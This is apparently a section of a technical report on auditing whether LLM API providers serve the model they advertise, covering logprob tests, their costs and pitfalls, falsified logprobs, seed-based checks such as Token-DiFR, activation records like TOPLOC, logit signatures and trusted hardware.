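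An API that returns only the sampled token's logprob provides much less information than one that lists the top tokens. At temperature 1, the server picks "Melbourne" in 9% of replies, so an auditor needs about 110 requests to get ten readings of its logprob, compared with ten requests if the API lists the top three tokens. Setting the temperature to 0 would give the auditor a reading of the top token from every request, but no readings of the others.

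Numerical noise can partly undo the effect of rounding. Suppose an API rounds logprobs to one decimal place, and the claimed model's value is −0.408 while the substitute's is −0.433. Without noise, the API would report −0.4 for both models every time, and no number of queries could separate them. If the values vary with a standard deviation of 0.02 before rounding, the API reports −0.5 in about 2% of the claimed model's replies and 20% of the substitute's. About 30 requests are then enough to tell the two apart, compared with seven for unrounded values.

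Some rounding happens inside the model. The BF16 number format keeps so few digits that a logit between 16 and 32 can change only in steps of 0.125. A server that stores its logits in this format will return logprobs that also change in steps rather than gradually.

A provider could also add random noise to protect its model. The number of queries a test needs grows with the square of the total noise, so in the earlier two-token example, doubling the noise from 0.02 to 0.04 raises the number from about seven to about 28. This is a weak defence against an audit. For the logprob test to need as many queries as the text test, which took 17,300 in that example, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 1. A typical reported probability would then be wrong by a factor of 2.7, and honest customers would have little use for it.

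Averaging removes only errors that are independent from one request to the next. If a provider computed the added noise from the prompt, the same prompt would receive the same error every time. For independent noise $s$, a constant offset $c$ and $n$ requests, the typical error of the average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{n} + c^2}$$

With $s = 0.02$ and $c = 0.01$, the error is 0.014 after four requests and 0.0102 after 100, and more requests can't bring it below 0.01. This offset, like those from serving software, matters only in a comparison with a local copy. In that comparison, using many different prompts helps if each has its own error, but not if the same offset affects them all.

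### Before or after temperature

The largest honest discrepancy may come from the point at which the server computes the logprobs. By definition, logprobs refer to temperature 1, but serving software may instead report the probabilities it actually samples from, after it has applied the temperature and removed unlikely tokens. The same model with the same logits then produces quite different numbers:

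| Token | Before any setting | After temperature 0.5 | After top-p of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | −0.408 | −0.143 | −0.313 |
| Sydney | −1.408 | −2.143 | −1.313 |
| Melbourne | −2.408 | −4.143 | removed |

In the first example of this kind, the substitute changed the logprob of "Canberra" by only 0.131. Reporting the logprob after applying a temperature of 0.5 changes it by 0.265, so an auditor who compared an API that does this with a local copy that doesn't would falsely accuse an honest provider. A change test can raise the same false alarm if a software update switches the API between reporting logprobs before and after temperature is applied.

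If the API accepts a temperature setting, the auditor can send the same prompt at two temperatures to find out whether the API computes logprobs before or after applying temperature. When the temperature is lowered from 1 to 0.5, the gap between the logprobs of "Canberra" and "Sydney" stays at 1 if they are computed before, and grows to 2 if they are computed after. Requesting a temperature of 1 makes both conventions give the same values, provided that the API applies that setting. Comparing gaps instead of single values also cancels the effect of top-p on the remaining tokens, because the cutoff raises all their logprobs by the same amount, here 0.094.

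Repetition penalties are harder to undo because they change the logits of only some tokens. Testing the first output token avoids any penalty based only on text the model has already generated.

### What hidden probabilities cost to estimate

Without logprobs, an auditor has to estimate a token's probability $p$ from its share of $n$ replies, which has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. If $p$ is 0.5 and the auditor wants a standard error of 0.01, this gives

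$$n = \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.01^2} = 2{,}500$$

A single returned logprob with noise of 0.02 is just as precise, because for a token with a probability of about 0.5, an error of 0.02 in the logprob is an error of about 0.01 in the probability.

Less likely tokens require many more replies. The table shows how many replies an auditor needs to match a logprob with noise of 0.02, and what those replies would cost at the GPT-4.1 prices that Chauvin and colleagues used, if each is one token long.

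| Probability of the token | Replies needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,500 | $0.04 |
| 0.1 | 22,500 | $0.36 |
| 0.01 | 247,500 | $4 |
| 0.001 | about 2.5 million | $40 |

Hiding logprobs adds very little to the cost of a single audit of a likely token. The number of requests is a bigger problem, because sending thousands of copies of one prompt can exceed a rate limit or reveal the audit. For hourly monitoring, collecting 2,500 replies each time would cost about $355 a year, compared with $0.14 for a single logprob request each time. With a reasoning model, the auditor also pays for the reasoning before each one-word answer.

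Logit bias is a much cheaper method where a provider still allows it together with a temperature of 0, which makes the server return the token with the highest logit. The auditor adds a bias to a hidden token and asks for one token of output. If the hidden token comes out, the bias is larger than the gap between that token's original logit and the top one, so the auditor tries a smaller bias. Otherwise, the auditor tries a larger one. Starting from a range of 0 to 20, ten steps locate the gap to within about 0.02, although numerical noise makes the last few steps unreliable, so the auditor should repeat them.

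The same trick can turn an ordinary prompt into a near-tie for a test like B3IT, so testers wouldn't have to search for natural near-ties. It doesn't work on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, because neither accepts a temperature setting.

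## Can a provider report false log-probabilities?

A provider can report false logprobs because nothing in an ordinary API ties the returned number to the computation that chose the token. In the example about Australia's capital, the substitute gives "Canberra" a logprob of −0.539. If the provider reports the claimed model's value of −0.408 instead, the number passes any comparison with a trusted copy, even though the substitute wrote the answer. None of the market studies described earlier tested for this, so they don't show how often it happens.

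### What false values do to a logprob test

Suppose a provider can obtain the claimed model's true logprobs for any prompt and reports them beside the substitute's text. The logprobs for the first token of a reply depend only on the prompt, so they have the same distribution as an honest provider's, including the usual numerical noise. A test of these values with a 5% false-alarm rate will therefore flag this provider 5% of the time, however many queries the auditor sends.

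For later tokens, the reported values also depend on the preceding text, which the substitute generated. But an auditor with a copy of the claimed model could compute the same values from that text, so the reported values provide no additional evidence. With such a provider, the auditor can use only the delivered tokens as evidence, so the logprob test loses its efficiency. In the earlier two-token example, the auditor would need about 17,300 queries instead of seven.

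Comparing the logprobs of a whole reply, token by token, with those from a local copy of the claimed model has the same weakness. A match shows that the claimed model would compute those values for that text, but not that it wrote the text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a paper on verifying model output, raises this objection to LOGIC, a scheme that checks the top 20 logprobs at selected positions.

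### What the provider needs

The argument assumes that the provider has access to the claimed model, accepts the cost of running it, and reports consistent values for every prompt.

A developer or a host of an open-weight model can easily get the real model's logprobs for any text. A reseller of a closed model has only the developer's API, which normally returns logprobs only for text the model generates. The reseller could get true values for the first token of a reply but would struggle to get them for the rest of the substitute's text. Logprobs for long replies are therefore better evidence against a reseller than against a host with the weights.

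Karvonen and colleagues argue that a provider has to run the genuine model to produce convincing records of its internal values, and so pays the costs it wanted to avoid. The same reasoning applies to logprobs, but judging by their own figures, the provider would probably still save money, though less. They note that a model often processes existing text three to five times as fast as it generates new text, because it can handle all the tokens in parallel. If a reply costs $1 to generate with the genuine model and $0.20 with the substitute, running the genuine model over the substitute's reply to get true logprobs brings the total to between $0.40 and $0.53. The provider pays this extra cost only when a customer asks for logprobs, so if one request in 20 does, the average cost stays below $0.22. The provider also has to keep the genuine model loaded on a machine, which could be a serious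 burden for a small company.

A provider that doesn't run the claimed model might store that model's logprobs in advance. Chauvin and colleagues reply that storing them for all prompts would take too much memory. A rough calculation supports this. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 120 bytes per list of 20 logprobs, the lists take up 12 megabytes for all one-token prompts, 1.2 terabytes for all two-token prompts, and 120,000 terabytes for all three-token prompts. An auditor can thus rule out complete storage by using slightly longer prompts. At GPT-4.1 prices, sending a 33-token prompt every hour costs only about $1 a year. But this argument doesn't apply to a provider that computes the values when a request arrives.

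Stored values might also be too regular. Genuine logprobs usually fluctuate, so a value that stays the same to the last digit for weeks is worth investigating. It isn't proof of false reporting, because an honest provider may use kernels that remove the noise or may cache recent replies.

Chauvin and colleagues add that false values may create inconsistencies an auditor could find, and that exposure would hurt the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. The risk to reputation could plausibly deter a large company, which would find it hard to explain false logprobs as carelessness. It would be less likely to deter an anonymous reseller that can reopen under another name.

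### Checking the numbers against the text

If reported logprobs are genuine, they predict how often each token appears. Suppose an API reports a probability of 0.60 for a token, and the auditor sends the same prompt 100 times at temperature 1. The token should appear about 60 times. If it appears $k$ times in $n$ replies and the reported probability is $p$, the deviation in standard deviations is

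$$z = \frac{k - np}{\sqrt{np(1-p)}}$$

With 42 appearances, this gives (42 − 60)/4.9, or about −3.7. An honest provider would produce a deviation this large less than once in 1,000 such checks. None of the audits described so far ran this frequency check, so the figures given here for running it are calculated rather than measured.

The check needs as many queries as a text test because both count sampled tokens. The sample-size formula is the same as before, with the reported probability in place of the known honest one. An auditor would need about 360 replies to detect that a provider reports 0.665 for "Canberra" when the substitute produces it with probability 0.583, and again 17,300 in the two-token example. The only saving is over a test that compares two sets of text, because the reported value replaces the reference replies that such a test has to collect.

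A mismatch shows that the reported values don't describe the process that chose the tokens. A substitute reported with its own true logprobs would also match, so to identify the model, the auditor also has to compare the reported values with those of a reference model.

| What the provider does | Reported values and reference model | Reported values and token frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Serves the claimed model with its true values | Match | Match |
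| Serves a substitute with the substitute's values | Differ | Match |
| Serves a substitute with the claimed model's values | Match | Differ |
| Serves a substitute with invented values | Differ | Differ |

Comparing the reported log-probabilities with the reference takes few queries, but comparing them with token frequencies takes many. If they pass both comparisons, this implies that the text fits the claimed model, to the precision that the token counts allow. An auditor with the weights can reach the same conclusion without the reported values by scoring the text on a local copy of the model.

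The auditor can check the reported probabilities without repeating one prompt many times. The API reports a probability for the top token at each position in a reply. If these probabilities are accurate, their sum is the expected number of positions at which the server picks the top token. For example, if the API reports 0.70 at every position in 100 replies of 30 tokens each, the expected number is 2,100, with a standard deviation of 25, so a count of 2,000 would be 4.0 standard deviations too low. However, the errors can cancel out if the substitute picks the top token too often on some prompts and too rarely on others.

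This version is useful for closed models, whose weights the auditor cannot access. If the provider reports the claimed model's true log-probabilities for the substitute's text, the auditor does not need to compute them.

An honest provider can fail the frequency check if its API calculates the reported logprobs before applying the sampling settings. With a hidden top-p of 0.9, for example, the genuine model would answer "Canberra" 73.1% of the time while the API reported 66.5%, a gap of about 4.4 standard deviations after 1,000 replies. A fault in the sampling code has a similar effect. Karvonen and colleagues recount that one of the 2025 bugs at Anthropic prevented the server from choosing the most likely tokens. A frequency check could have revealed such a bug if the API had returned logprobs, even though the weights were genuine.

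### Recognised audit prompts

A provider that recognises audit prompts can evade both text tests and logprob tests by sending only those prompts to the genuine model. Cai and colleagues point out that it can return the genuine model's logprobs along with the text, so even a perfect test of either kind would not detect the substitution.

The auditor also needs many more queries if the provider recognises only some of the audit prompts, by the same rule as for partial substitution. If the provider recognises 90% of the prompts, the substitute answers only a tenth of them, and the auditor needs 100 times as many queries. At 98%, the rate that Tian's word-frequency filter achieved, the auditor needs 2,500 times as many.

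Ordinary, unpublished prompts reduce this risk for logprob tests too, since almost any prompt works. But requests for logprobs are unusual, and a provider could treat them all differently. If most customers never request logprobs, passing a logprob test is therefore weak evidence about the service they receive. To check for different treatment, the auditor can send ordinary prompts, request logprobs for half of them, and test whether the two sets of output text differ.

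Text can mislead an auditor even when the provider doesn't recognise the prompts. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, average log-likelihood detected a deliberately adjusted 4-bit copy little better than chance. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, report that a weaker model can imitate a stronger one's text fingerprint well enough to pass representative tests. They argue, however, that such imitation cannot fool an auditor with unlimited resources.

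### Sharing the random seed

A more reliable approach is to remove the randomness that makes text weak evidence. Many servers sample by adding a random number to each logit and returning the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting value, or seed. An auditor who chooses the seed and knows how the server uses it can predict which token the claimed model should return.

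Take the Australian example at temperature 1, with random numbers of 0.5, 1.4 and 0.1.

| Token | Claimed model's logit | Claimed model's total | Substitute's logit | Substitute's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Sydney | 1 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Melbourne | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

With this seed, the claimed model returns "Canberra" and the substitute returns "Sydney". Token-DiFR, the method Karvonen's team proposes, scores each returned token by subtracting its total from the highest total, using the claimed model to compute both. "Sydney" scores 2.5 − 2.4 = 0.1, and "Canberra" scores 0. Rounding can also change which token has the highest total when two totals are almost equal, so the method averages the scores over many tokens.

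The auditor no longer needs returned logprobs, so the provider can't hide a substitute by falsifying them. In tests on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, more than 98% of an honest server's tokens matched the prediction exactly. Token-DiFR separated a 4-bit copy from the original with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 output tokens. According to the paper, it also detects 8-bit copies within a few thousand tokens.

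Differences between honest set-ups remain a problem. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest of the three models, switching from vLLM to Hugging Face Transformers changed the scores about as much as storing the model's intermediate results in 8 bits. The researchers therefore left Transformers out of their main group of honest set-ups for that model. Even then, the test distinguished a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 with an AUC of only 0.77 after 10,000 tokens. Other ways of combining the token scores did better on some small deviations.

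Token-DiFR requires the claimed model's weights. It also requires the provider to let customers set a seed, and to either disclose its sampling code or use a standard version. vLLM supports seeds, but a provider that uses it might not let customers set them.

At temperature 0, sampling involves no random numbers, so an auditor needs no seed. Karvonen's team used this setting in November 2025 to check five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's text was close to that of the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's was close to that of the 8-bit copy it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of their difference. The check covers only requests at temperature 0, so a dishonest provider could use the genuine model for those and a substitute for the rest.

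### Records of internal values

A provider could instead give the auditor a record of the model's internal values, called activations, to recompute. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) takes the 128 largest values from the model's final hidden layer once every 32 tokens and compresses them into 258 bytes. The auditor runs the same text through a trusted copy of the model and checks whether the largest values agree within a tolerance.

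In their experiments, the method distinguished every model, altered prompt and number format (32-bit and 16-bit) they tried, with no false alarms. Preliminary tests on 8-bit computation left only a small margin. Activation-DiFR, a similar method from Karvonen's team, detected a 4-bit copy with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens.

These activation records are much harder to invent than a few logprobs, but they don't show which model chose the tokens. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC can't detect a provider that writes the text with a small model and runs the large one only to produce the record. For this reason, Karvonen's team recommends combining activation records with a shared seed.

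Records do help when a provider can recognise audit prompts, because the auditor can choose which replies to check after receiving them. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes this arrangement for training a model with untrusted outside computers. Each computer submits a record with every batch of text, without knowing which batches the project will check, and loses its reward if a check fails. If an auditor checks a random 5% of batches and each check is reliable, a provider that cheats on 100 batches has a 0.6% chance of avoiding detection. The provider must change its software to produce the records, and the auditor must have the model's weights.

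### A signature in the logprobs

A tester can detect some false logprobs from their geometry. Before the last layer, almost all language models rescale their internal numbers to a fixed length, which places them on the surface of a sphere. The last layer stretches and rotates this sphere into an ellipse with thousands of dimensions, so a complete list of a model's logprobs always corresponds to a point on that model's ellipse. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) propose using this ellipse as a signature in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*.

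Suppose a model has only two internal numbers, 0.6 and 0.8, whose squares add up to 1, and its last layer multiplies them by 3 and 2. The outputs are 1.8 and 1.6. To check them, the auditor reverses the multiplication:

$$\left(\frac{1.8}{3}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{1.6}{2}\right)^2 = 1$$

If someone changed 1.8 to 1.9, the sum would be 1.04, and the point would no longer lie on the ellipse. In a test on four open-weight models, the model that had produced a set of logprobs was always the closest match, by several orders of magnitude.

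An outsider can't easily produce new points on a closed model's ellipse. Finlayson's team estimates that collecting enough outputs to reconstruct the ellipse of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost more than $150,000. They extrapolate that calculating the ellipse from such outputs would take thousands of years for a typical model with 70 billion parameters. But anyone with the weights can calculate the ellipse directly, so the signature offers no protection against a dishonest host of an open-weight model. The signature also depends only on the final normalization and last layer, so a quantized or fine-tuned copy that leaves both unchanged would have the same one.

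The check requires logprobs for at least as many tokens as the model has hidden dimensions, usually thousands, but most APIs return at most 20. For a closed model, the developer would also have to give the ellipse to a trusted third party. Finlayson and colleagues note that the signature authenticates each list of logprobs separately, not the sequence of tokens, so a provider could still attach a genuine list to another model's text.

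### Trusted hardware

Trusted hardware can let a customer check that both the text and the logprobs come from the promised model. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner can't secretly alter. The hardware signs a statement of which program and weights it has loaded, and the customer compares it with published values. The customer's encrypted connection must also end inside the protected area, because otherwise the provider could show a valid statement from one machine and answer from another.

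In 2025, Cai and colleagues measured how much protection slows Llama-3-8B on an Nvidia H100. With 64 simultaneous requests, protection reduced the number of tokens per second by 2.9% and increased the wait for the first token by 16%. With one request at a time, it reduced the speed by 15%. These figures come from a small model on a single chip, so they may not hold for a large model spread across many chips.

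The provider must install suitable chips and offer signed statements to customers. Auditors need to inspect the serving software and have a trustworthy fingerprint of the correct weights. They don't need to run the model, so this approach is possible for closed models if the developer publishes the fingerprint. Customers must trust the chip manufacturer instead of the provider.

Zero-knowledge proofs could remove even that dependence by proving that a particular model performed the computation, without revealing its weights, but they are far too slow for ordinary use. Ong's team calculates that one such system would need about 23 days to generate a proof for a 2,000-token reply from a model with 13 billion parameters.
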